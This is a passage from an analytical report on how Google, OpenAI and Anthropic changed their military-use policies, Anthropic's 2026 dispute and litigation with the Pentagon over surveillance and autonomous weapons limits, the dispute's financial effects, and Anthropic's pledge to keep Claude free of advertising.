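Google made its promise first, in 2018. After an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, it let the contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, as the privacy group EPIC recounts in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Google deleted that promise in February 2025. According to the Jersey Evening Post (2025), the old principles ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", while the new ones commit Google to "appropriate human oversight". Google explained the change by saying that "democracies should lead in AI development", as Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*.

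OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when it removed those words from its policy without announcing the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the removal. OpenAI first said it had rewritten the policy to make it clearer, then added that it wanted to take on some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It still prohibited every customer, including the military, from using its models to develop or use weapons.

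Anthropic's written rules never excluded the military as a customer. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited helping to design or use weapons, covert tracking of people, and "battlefield management applications". That policy made no exception for governments, but the *Usage Policy* (2024) introduced one.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | Promises not to develop weapons or surveillance that violates international norms |
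| 15 September 2023 | Anthropic | Bans designing or using weapons, covert tracking and battlefield management |
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Drops its ban on "military and warfare"; keeps a ban on developing or using weapons |
| 6 June 2024 | Anthropic | Allows itself to agree different limits with selected governments |
| 4 February 2025 | Google | Deletes its promise on weapons and surveillance |
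| August 2025 | Anthropic | Rewords its law-enforcement rules and says their substance is unchanged |
| 29 October 2025 | OpenAI | Adopts one policy for all products, banning weapons development, procurement and use |
| 26 February 2026 | Anthropic | Refuses to let the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful use" |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI | Agrees to "all lawful purposes" in classified systems, with some limits |
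| 2 March 2026 | OpenAI | Adds a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans |
| 28 April 2026 | Google | Agrees to "any lawful government purpose" in classified systems, according to press reports |
| 12 November 2026 | Anthropic | Extends its weapons ban to software for targeting and fire control |
| 20 November 2026 | OpenAI | Requires its own approval for national security uses, with exceptions case by case |

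Anthropic relaxed its rules in the same year as OpenAI. It keeps two archived policies dated 6 June 2024, and only one includes the sentence about government contracts. The company seems to have added this exception without changing the date.

Anthropic's law-enforcement rules also changed more than it acknowledged. When it reworded them in 2025, it said the update "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". But the 2024 policy banned all official law-enforcement uses except a few, such as office work and searches for missing persons, while the current policy bans a list of uses and leaves the rest open. Police can therefore use Claude in ways the 2024 text prohibited, which is a change in what is allowed unless Anthropic was already reading that text more loosely than it was written.

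### What Anthropic prohibits now

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. It prohibits designing, producing, modifying or testing weapons, and mounting them on drones or other vehicles. It also prohibits developing or operating software that runs weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". The 2024 version had no such wording and had dropped the earlier ban on helping to "utilize" weapons. As written, Anthropic's weapons rule became narrower in 2024 and much broader after the dispute with the Pentagon.

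The surveillance rule prohibits tracking people's location, biometrics, online activity, communications or associations without their consent. Its examples include facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management. Customers also may not use Claude to build tools for such surveillance, find material for a government to censor, or suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest.

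Those rules apply to ordinary customers, but Anthropic may agree to different ones with a government if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. When Anthropic first described these exceptions in 2024, it said they allowed lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of military action early enough for diplomacy. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help article dated 16 March, still gives foreign intelligence as its only example. It says the bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons remain.

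The help article is hard to reconcile with how the Pentagon was using Claude. Less than three weeks earlier, Amodei had written that the department used Claude for cyber operations and operational planning, which sounds a lot like battlefield management, and he named only two uses that its contracts had always excluded. The article also limits the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier of safeguards than Anthropic has applied to its strongest models since 2025. The contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which of the published bans Anthropic has waived, or for which models.

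### The two limits it kept

The first limit concerns mass domestic surveillance. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but he objects to using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Under current law, he notes, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but a powerful model could automatically combine them into a comprehensive picture of every person's life. He argues that such surveillance is legal only because the law doesn't yet account for what AI can do.

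The second limit concerns fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defines as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He objects mainly because he thinks today's models make too many mistakes to run such weapons safely. He says using them now would endanger American troops and civilians, and that the models can't exercise the judgement of trained soldiers. He doesn't object to the weapons in principle and thinks they may prove critical to national defence. He says Anthropic offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but the department didn't accept. This limit could therefore lapse once Anthropic thinks the technology is good enough, whereas the objection to surveillance would grow stronger as models improve.

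These two limits still permit a great deal. Amodei calls partly autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy". Under the two limits alone, Claude could rank a hundred possible targets for an officer who then approved each strike. The surveillance limit doesn't protect foreigners, and it may not protect an American whom the government singles out, because it covers only mass surveillance.

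Lucy Suchman, a scholar of AI at Lancaster University, criticised this kind of distinction when OpenAI changed its policy in 2024. She told The Intercept that it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting systems while claiming to have no part in weapons, since a weapon depends on the command and control systems around it. Her criticism applies equally to a company that sells operational planning.

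Anthropic also slightly simplifies the history of the limits. In its lawsuit against the department, it asserts that its usage policy has "always conveyed" its opposition to the two uses. The 2023 policy named neither use, but it banned both in effect by prohibiting helping anyone to use weapons or to track people covertly. The two limits look like the part of a broader ban that Anthropic kept when it began selling to the military. A columnist at Lawfare, a publication on national security law, supported the lawsuit and called the government's conduct "a gross abuse", but advised Anthropic that its red lines "need some refinement".

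### The Pentagon's reply

The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, called this a commonsense request and said no company would dictate how the department makes operational decisions, as quoted by Common Dreams. By OpenAI's account, the department also told the company that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it. If that is true, Anthropic turned down a contract over something its customer did not intend to do.

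Parnell's position has a serious argument behind it. Elected officials and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can replace at least some of them, whereas nobody elected Amodei. A commander who relies on Claude also needs to know that Anthropic won't object halfway through a mission.

Anthropic replied that it has never wanted a role in operational decisions and that its exceptions concern broad areas of use. Amodei added that the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he accepted that the department could choose another supplier. These replies answer the worry about interference in a mission fairly well, but they don't fully answer the point about democracy, because Anthropic was withholding its product from some practices that Congress had left legal. Still, declining to sell something doesn't overrule Congress, and the government remained free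 to buy from someone else. The word "lawful" also protects less than it might seem to when an agency interprets the law for itself and works in secret.

Which side had the better argument hardly matters for judging Anthropic's motives, because a sincere company could be wrong about who should decide.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI signed its agreement the day after Amodei's refusal and published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It claimed the same two red lines as Anthropic and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. Outsiders cannot check that comparison, because Anthropic's contract is secret and OpenAI published only part of its own.

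The extract on weapons is weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. The contract bars OpenAI's system from directing autonomous weapons on its own, but only where a law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The contract also cites a January 2023 department directive that calls for rigorous testing of AI in such weapons. The directive also calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

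The department could rewrite its own policy later. OpenAI says this wouldn't matter, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The extracts support this reading only in part, because they give a date for the directive but not for the phrase about human control.

OpenAI's surveillance terms, as amended, are stronger. The first version prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the parties added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The new clause also covers personal data bought from commercial sources, which was Amodei's example. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The amended terms go further than Anthropic's limit in one respect, since they prohibit the deliberate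 tracking of a single American as well as mass surveillance. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave it unclear whether the terms cover Americans' data collected incidentally during foreign intelligence work.

OpenAI relies on technical controls as well. The department can reach the models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety filters on that service, and OpenAI employees with security clearances help oversee the work. The company argues that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon would need a model running on the device. That may be true of a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its signal, but a weapon with a working data link could take instructions from a model in a data centre. The filters and staff are better protection, if they work as described, because they could catch a use that a contract merely forbids.

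OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still ban developing, procuring and using weapons, but let the company grant exceptions to approved partners, much as Anthropic's policy does. OpenAI's principles for national security work limit those exceptions. The principles do not rule out targeting, and they don't require a human to decide on every action a system takes, provided people have set the type of target, the area and the duration.

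Suppose an officer orders a group of drones to attack any tank inside a ten-kilometre square for the next two hours. OpenAI's principles could permit a model to choose and attack the individual tanks, after what the company calls "heightened scrutiny". Anthropic's limit seems to prohibit this, since no person selects or approves the targets. But a lawyer could argue that the officer's order keeps a human in the loop and that the drones aren't fully autonomous.

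Google appears to have accepted the loosest terms, though the evidence comes from an anonymous source who spoke to The Information. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the contract says Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that the contract also denies Google any veto over lawful uses and requires the company to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its filters. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

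Hours before news of Google's classified AI deal with the Pentagon came out, more than 560 employees published a letter urging the company to refuse such a deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A similar outcry ended Google's part in Project Maven in 2018, but this time the company told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

Google's limits differ from Anthropic's in substance, because Google apparently can't enforce them. OpenAI's limits differ clearly from Anthropic's on weapons, but much less on surveillance. Less is known about the terms that xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted. Saying that all six companies abandoned the limits Anthropic defended would overstate how much they differ from Anthropic.

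### What an opportunist would have done

A restriction doesn't reduce a company's revenue until a customer wants to do what it forbids. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of Claude. An opportunistic company could therefore have kept the same limits for appearances until the Pentagon objected, so Anthropic's long record of having them before then is almost no evidence of commitment to safety.

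According to Amodei's statement, the department then threatened to remove Claude from its systems and label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Alternatively, it would force Anthropic to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei knew when he refused that doing so could be expensive.

An opportunist could easily have justified signing. The department said it had no plans for mass surveillance, and by Amodei's own account the models weren't ready for autonomous weapons, so signing would probably have changed little in the short run. Anthropic could also have pointed to existing law as its safeguard. OpenAI and Google both took roughly that course, but they are imperfect examples of how an opportunist would act. OpenAI may sincerely have believed that its filters and cleared staff would prevent more harm than a refusal would.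 Google signed two months after the government had begun punishing Anthropic, when even a company that cared about the limits might have given in.

Anthropic also had a selfish reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. If such a weapon killed the wrong people, Anthropic would share the blame, and a careful manufacturer won't sell a product for a job it can't do reliably. That motive is still a concern for safety, though a fairly ordinary commercial one. It explains much less about the surveillance limit, because Anthropic worried that the model would be too good at surveillance.

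The hardest question is whether Anthropic could have had OpenAI's terms. On 26 February, Anthropic said the language the department had offered "made virtually no progress" on protecting its two limits (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's surveillance amendment came four days later, on 2 March. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms and doesn't know why Anthropic couldn't reach the same deal. If the department would have given Anthropic the amended terms, Anthropic held out after 2 March partly out of distrust or pride. Its original refusal is better evidence of its commitment to safety, because it came before those terms existed.

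If we guess that 60 of 100 committed companies and 20 of 100 opportunistic ones would have refused on 26 February, a reader who was 50% confident that Anthropic is committed to safety should become 75% confident. A reader who thinks the department was already willing to grant protections as good as OpenAI's should assume that more opportunists would have refused, because holding out for better wording would have seemed fairly safe. If 40 of them would have refused, confidence should rise only to 60%.

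## What the Pentagon dispute cost and what it brought in

The government punished Anthropic the day after Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, with penalties that went well beyond cancelling a contract. Anthropic sued, and its executives had to estimate the company's losses under oath to win an urgent order from a judge. The losses are therefore better documented than those in the Chinese case. The dispute also brought Anthropic new customers and much admiration.

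### From the contract to the courts

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. The department had been using Claude since March under a usage policy written for government, according to a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In September 2025 the department insisted on "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, months of talks reached an impasse over those two exceptions.

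On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that military contractors must stop doing business with it. Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* points out that the government usually reserves that label for firms from unfriendly countries, such as China's Huawei.

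Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Manson and Eastland reported in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that American forces were still using Claude in operations against Iran that week.

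Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It lost one case and won the other.

| Law | Risk it covers | Court | Rulings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Federal district court in northern California | 26 March: judge suspends the designation. 27 August: she strikes it down |
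| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Sabotage by "any person", or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | 8 April: panel refuses to suspend the designation. 25 September: panel upholds it, 2–1 |

The California case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March, calling the government's theory "Orwellian". In August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, rejecting only the claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. Her evidence included a department memo that raised Anthropic's risk level because of its dealings with the press. According to Mondaq, the official who wrote the memo, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei the day after the designation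 became final to say that they were "very close here" on a contract. Lin saw no sign of a genuine fear of sabotage in that email.

The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law much more broadly. The two judges held that Anthropic manipulates its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Claude had refused some requests from government users, so they thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system built on it would fail when needed. They also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk, she objected that any contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security, which she doubted Congress had intended.

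Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Anthropic's victory in California doesn't protect contractors that rely on Claude for government work. Until Anthropic wins in the D.C. Circuit, they face legal risk and disruption, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned clients in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

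### How "hundreds of millions" became "billions"

Anthropic filed its lawsuits on 9 March with declarations from several executives, including finance chief Krishna Rao and chief commercial officer Paul Smith. The table lists the figures Reuters reported from those declarations, along with the contract's ceiling and the share of revenue given in the S-1.

| Business at stake | Figure | What the figure is |
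|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon contract | Up to $200 million | A ceiling over two years |
| All contracts with government agencies | Under 1% of annual revenue | Actual sales, from the S-1 |
| Work tied to the Pentagon | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 | A sworn forecast |
| Negotiations with financial firms | About $180 million | Deals disrupted, not necessarily lost |
| One partner that switched to a rival's model | More than $100 million | Sales that Anthropic had expected later |
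| The whole company | "Multiple billions" of dollars in 2026 | A sworn forecast |

Press reports that put the loss at hundreds of millions mostly describe contracts in immediate danger, as in Asianet Newsable's summary of the lawsuit. Reports of billions rely on Rao's forecast for the whole company. He had to guess how many ordinary businesses would drop Claude because they thought the ban applied to them or because they didn't want trouble with the government. These figures overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice.

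The contract itself was the smallest loss. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that, according to the S-1, all agency contracts together made up less than 1% of annual revenue. One percent of 2025 revenue is $46 million, so if the percentage applies to 2025, Anthropic earned less from all agencies that year than a quarter of the contract's $200 million ceiling. In August 2025 it offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 each to win users who might pay more later.

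The loss of other federal work was therefore mostly a loss of future sales. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, removed Anthropic from its AI platform and its main purchasing schedule, and civilian agencies began replacing Claude. Those agencies could have become large customers, but nobody can say how large. Amodei also offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the changeover.

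Defence contractors probably mattered more. Gamereactor's *Pentagon officially labels Anthropic a supply chain risk* names Lockheed Martin as one that began to distance itself from Anthropic. Mondaq describes contractors certifying that they didn't use Claude and rebuilding their internal tools around other models. Palantir's Maven system, which military operators use to handle battlefield data, used Claude as one of its models. When a contractor buys Claude and builds it into a product for the Pentagon, Anthropic may well record the contractor as the customer, so the 1% figure could leave out much of the military business.

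The ban's limited scope kept these losses down. The order under the 2018 law covers Claude's use in defence work, so a manufacturer could stop using it on a missile programme but keep using it for payroll. Thubron reports in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* that Microsoft said it would keep working with Anthropic on projects outside defence. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors all commercial dealings with the company.

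### How many commercial customers left

Most of the billions in forecast losses would have had to come from commercial customers, and Anthropic described that risk differently to customers and in court. On 5 March, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) assured customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. Four days later, Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the company might lose billions.

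Both statements can be true. Amodei was describing what the Pentagon's letter required, and Rao was predicting how nervous customers would behave. Smith declared that more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm* quotes the claim that companies had put "pencils down" on projects. Still, each statement suited its audience, since Amodei was addressing customers who needed calming and Rao was addressing a court that would act quickly only if the harm was serious.

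The D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the designation in April but took the forecast seriously. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, the panel credited evidence of cancelled federal contracts, departing business customers and billions in projected losses. The panel also noted that Anthropic couldn't recover the losses from the government even if it won. But the judges were ruling on an urgent request and did not test whether Rao's projection was right.

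By October Anthropic had seven months of actual sales to compare with that forecast. In its prospectus, it described losses only as a possibility, warning that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the government's actions. It also warned that customers could delay or forgo purchases, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A company takes a legal risk if it tells investors that a serious loss might happen when it knows the loss already has. The wording is therefore some evidence against a collapse in commercial sales, though not against a loss Anthropic couldn't measure.

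The number of large customers also grew. More than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each over the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express, up from a little over 950 the year before. Customers did not leave in large numbers, though Anthropic might have signed thousands more without the dispute.

The size of the forecast loss relative to Anthropic's revenue also depends on the date. If "multiple billions" means $3 billion, the loss equalled 21% of Anthropic's mid-February run rate of about $14 billion, but 9% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A loss of $300 million, at the low end of the sworn figures, would be 2% of the February run rate. These amounts are lost sales, not lost profits, and don't subtract any revenue from reselling the capacity.

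### New users and public support

The day after Hegseth's announcement, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The app analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American downloads of Claude rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day. It also estimated that uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled on 28 February, after OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic said that it had broken its record for new sign-ups every day that week, that free users had increased by more than 60% since January, and that paying subscribers had more than doubled that year.

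Only some of those gains can come from the dispute. Free users and subscribers both increased during weeks when Anthropic was also releasing new products and had just run Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots. The two-day jump in downloads is much better evidence of the dispute's effect, because nothing else explains its timing. But many people who download an app in protest soon stop using it, and few ever pay.

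Even so, it would have taken only about 420,000 lasting subscribers, each paying $20 a month, to replace the Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years, or an average of $100 million a year. But most of the newcomers were using Claude for free, and Anthropic had to serve them when capacity was short. Claude suffered a serious outage on 2 March, which the company blamed on unprecedented demand.

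Anthropic also won support from people who weren't buying its products. A group of former intelligence and military officials signed an open letter calling the designation a dangerous precedent. Supporters filed 15 briefs in the Washington case. In October, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were urging the court to rehear the case. Some of these supporters were probably defending limits on government power more than Anthropic, and would have done the same for a company they disliked.

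The effect on recruitment is harder to measure. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the two limits, and more than 30 filed a brief in Anthropic's favour. These are the people Anthropic most wants to hire, and a single leading researcher can be worth millions of dollars a year to an AI company. But signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and if applications increased, it would be hard to tell whether the dispute had attracted people or the shares, which were rising in value every month.

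### Why rising revenue doesn't settle the matter

The quarterly figures give little support for the conclusion that Anthropic's refusal brought in enough revenue to make up for what it lost, even though revenue multiplied after the dispute. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the annual total minus the earlier quarters.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
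| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | – |
| October–December 2025 | $2.05 billion | 49% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about 130% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Growth had already surged in the first quarter of 2026, and nearly two-thirds of that quarter had passed by 27 February. Anthropic's run rate was also rising quickly before that date, from about $9 billion at the end of December to $14 billion in mid-February, or roughly 34% a month. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* puts it at $47 billion around the end of May, a rise of about 41% a month from mid-February. At the earlier pace, the run rate would have reached $39 billion. The dispute might account for some of the $8 billion difference, but so might rounding in the first two figures or a good new model.

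Programming is the best explanation for the growth. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* attributes the second quarter's revenue largely to demand from developers and businesses for Claude Code and Anthropic's other business products. Companies that use Claude to write software usually care more about whether the code works than about autonomous weapons.

OpenAI is a rough comparison, since it signed with the Pentagon and faced a boycott for doing so. Its revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. Anthropic grew far faster, but OpenAI was already growing more slowly before the dispute, and it sold less to programmers.

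People who blame the dispute for Anthropic's slower third quarter have the same difficulty. Mowshowitz points instead to users' dislike of several recent Claude models and to strong competition from OpenAI. In October 2025 Anthropic was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026, and it had passed $80 billion by October 2026. That forecasting error was many times larger than the loss Rao predicted, so even a loss of several billion dollars could go unnoticed in these figures.

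### What Anthropic could foresee when it refused

Amodei knew on 26 February that refusing would probably end the contract, and he chose to accept that loss. He may not have fully believed the threat of a designation. He pointed out that it contradicted the threat to use the Defense Production Act, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. By Anthropic's account, the government had never publicly used the designation against an American company.

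The broadest penalties were harder to predict. Amodei didn't mention an order to every civilian agency, or a ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, in his statement. The ban did the most to alarm commercial customers, but it had no legal basis, and the government itself later disowned it in court. A careful lawyer advising Anthropic on 26 February would have predicted the loss of the contract and warned of the designation, but might never have considered the ban.

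Suppose Anthropic's executives saw a 90% chance of losing $100 million a year from the contract, a 30% chance of losing $500 million in work with contractors, and a 10% chance of losing $3 billion from frightened businesses. Their expected loss in the first year would then have been $540 million ($90 million plus $150 million plus $300 million), or about 4% of the run rate in mid-February. If they expected to resell 80% of the freed capacity, it falls to $108 million. These probabilities are guesses, and a more pessimistic executive would have expected to lose far more. But they show why the "billions" in the declarations shouldn't count in full as evidence of conscience, since much of that amount comes from a punishment that Anthropic neither chose nor expected.

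No executive would have planned on Claude overtaking ChatGPT in the App Store, which happened partly because OpenAI signed its own agreement at a moment that Sam Altman later admitted looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The surge in downloads therefore doesn't show that Anthropic refused for profit, though critics can fairly say that a company with a reputation for caution would have expected some praise for refusing.

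Anthropic also chose to refuse in public. If Lin is right that the government was retaliating against public criticism, a quiet refusal might have lost Anthropic little beyond the contract, but it would also have won no new customers. The publicity therefore increased both the losses and the gains, a trade that an opportunist with few government sales and a large consumer market might have welcomed. But an opportunist would also have had to accept a small chance of a ruinous fight with the government just as the company was preparing to sell shares.

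### Holding out once the penalty was known

After 27 February Anthropic could no longer hope that the threats were a bluff. It could still have changed its mind, because Michael was emailing about a contract in early March and OpenAI had just obtained better wording on surveillance. Amodei tried to calm the dispute by apologising for the tone of a leaked memo attacking the administration and offering to help the military through the changeover, but he kept both limits.

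The four weeks before Lin's injunction are the most informative part of the dispute, because giving in would have been the obvious way for Anthropic to stop its losses. Hegseth's ban on contractors was formally in force, customers were calling with doubts, and no judge had ruled. Anthropic's executives said under oath that billions of dollars were at risk.

An opportunistic company might have held out too. Anthropic had announced on 27 February that it would fight any designation in court, so retreating a week later would have humiliated it in front of its new admirers and its own staff. It had good reason to expect to win, since legal scholars thought it would. The government also still wanted its product, and Mondaq reports that officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Conceding might not have ended the dispute anyway. Thubron cites a person familiar with the talks who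 blamed their failure partly on public attacks on the company by Trump and his officials.

Holding out through March isn't independent of the original refusal, so it should count only for what it adds. Among companies that had already refused, perhaps 9 in 10 of those committed to safety would have held out that long, as would 6 in 10 of the opportunists, who by then had a reputation to protect. If a reader was 75% confident of Anthropic's commitment after the refusal, that confidence should rise to about 82%. If the reader was only 60% confident, because OpenAI's terms seemed to be on offer all along, it should rise to 69%.

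After that, holding out put less revenue at risk. Lin's injunction on 26 March suspended the measures that had frightened commercial customers, and Anthropic's sales outside government were soon growing by billions of dollars a quarter. When the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic in September, settling would have let the company leave an awkward warning to investors out of the prospectus it published a month later. Anthropic asked for a rehearing instead. By then its government contracts brought in less than 1% of its revenue, and after seven months of telling the public it would not give way, it had little to gain by doing so.

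## Keeping Claude free of advertising

On 4 February 2026, three weeks before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic promised that Claude would stay free of advertising. Claude had never carried ads, so the promise cost Anthropic no existing income, only money it might have earned from them later.

### What the promise covers

Anthropic promises in a post on its website, *Claude is a space to think*, that users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers won't influence Claude's answers, and that Claude won't mention companies' products for payment unless users ask for that.

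Claude can still help people shop. Users can ask it to compare mortgage rates or research running shoes, and Anthropic hopes it will eventually handle whole purchases and bookings. The company requires that users, not advertisers, start these exchanges.

That leaves open whether Anthropic could take commissions. Suppose a user asks Claude to buy running shoes, and the shop pays Anthropic 3% of the price. No advertiser started the exchange, but Anthropic would earn more if Claude favoured shops that pay. That incentive would conflict with the post's aim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer", though perhaps not with its rule. Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas* quotes Shirley Marschall, an advertising technology specialist who expects retailers to offer money for a place in such recommendations: "Let's see Anthropic turn that ad revenue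 down."

Anthropic also left itself room to introduce ads later. It promised only to be open about its reasons if it ever has to reconsider the policy. In its prospectus, it told investors that it had "chosen not to introduce that pressure" into Claude, which describes a past choice but doesn't commit the company to keeping it.

### OpenAI's plan and the Super Bowl commercials

On 16 January, OpenAI had announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test ads in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, a subscription costing $8 a month. Its more expensive plans would stay free of ads. OpenAI said the income would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits.

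The ads would be labeled and appear below an answer when a sponsor's product was relevant to the conversation. OpenAI promised that the ads would never influence answers, that it would not sell users' data to advertisers, and that it did not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". It also said it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18 or place them near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

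Anthropic's main example of the danger was a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. It argued that an assistant with advertisers has to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. OpenAI's rules would probably keep ads out of that conversation, since sleep is a health topic. Anthropic's better argument was that such rules tend to loosen once a company depends on the income. OpenAI's history gives this some support, because Altman had called advertising a "last resort" as recently as 2024.

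Anthropic advertised the contrast during the Super Bowl, the most expensive advertising slot on American television. Its four commercials, titled "Betrayal", "Deception", "Treachery" and "Violation", showed an AI adviser breaking off from a personal conversation to push a product, and ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." OpenAI had promised not to do that kind of advertising, so Altman had some grounds for calling the campaign dishonest. Ads had also come to AI well before 2026. Microsoft had allowed them in its chatbot since September 2023, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026).

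The campaign was plainly marketing, but it also made the promise harder to break. If Anthropic ever sells ads, its competitors can replay the commercials, which would embarrass it much more than a quiet post would.

### How much advertising could bring in

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that by early December 2026, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, republished by Hindustan Times, 2026). In November, it had told investors that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, paid for the product (*OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, PYMNTS, 2026). That implies about 1.18 billion weekly users, of whom 1.08 billion pay nothing, so ads earn OpenAI about $2.80 a year per free user. The true figure is slightly lower because some paying users on the Go plan also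 see ads.

Estimates of Claude's audience vary more than fourfold. The analytics firm Sensor Tower counted 56 million monthly users of the Claude app in the second quarter of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Become Fastest App To Reach 1 Billion Monthly Active Users* (2026). Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market* (2026) cites a Sensor Tower figure of 245 million for May, which is probably higher because it includes the website. Sensor Tower (2026) publishes a measure that combines app and web users, and attributes much of Claude's growth to the web. A rival firm, Similarweb, estimated that Claude's website had 111 million visitors in August, according to Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*.

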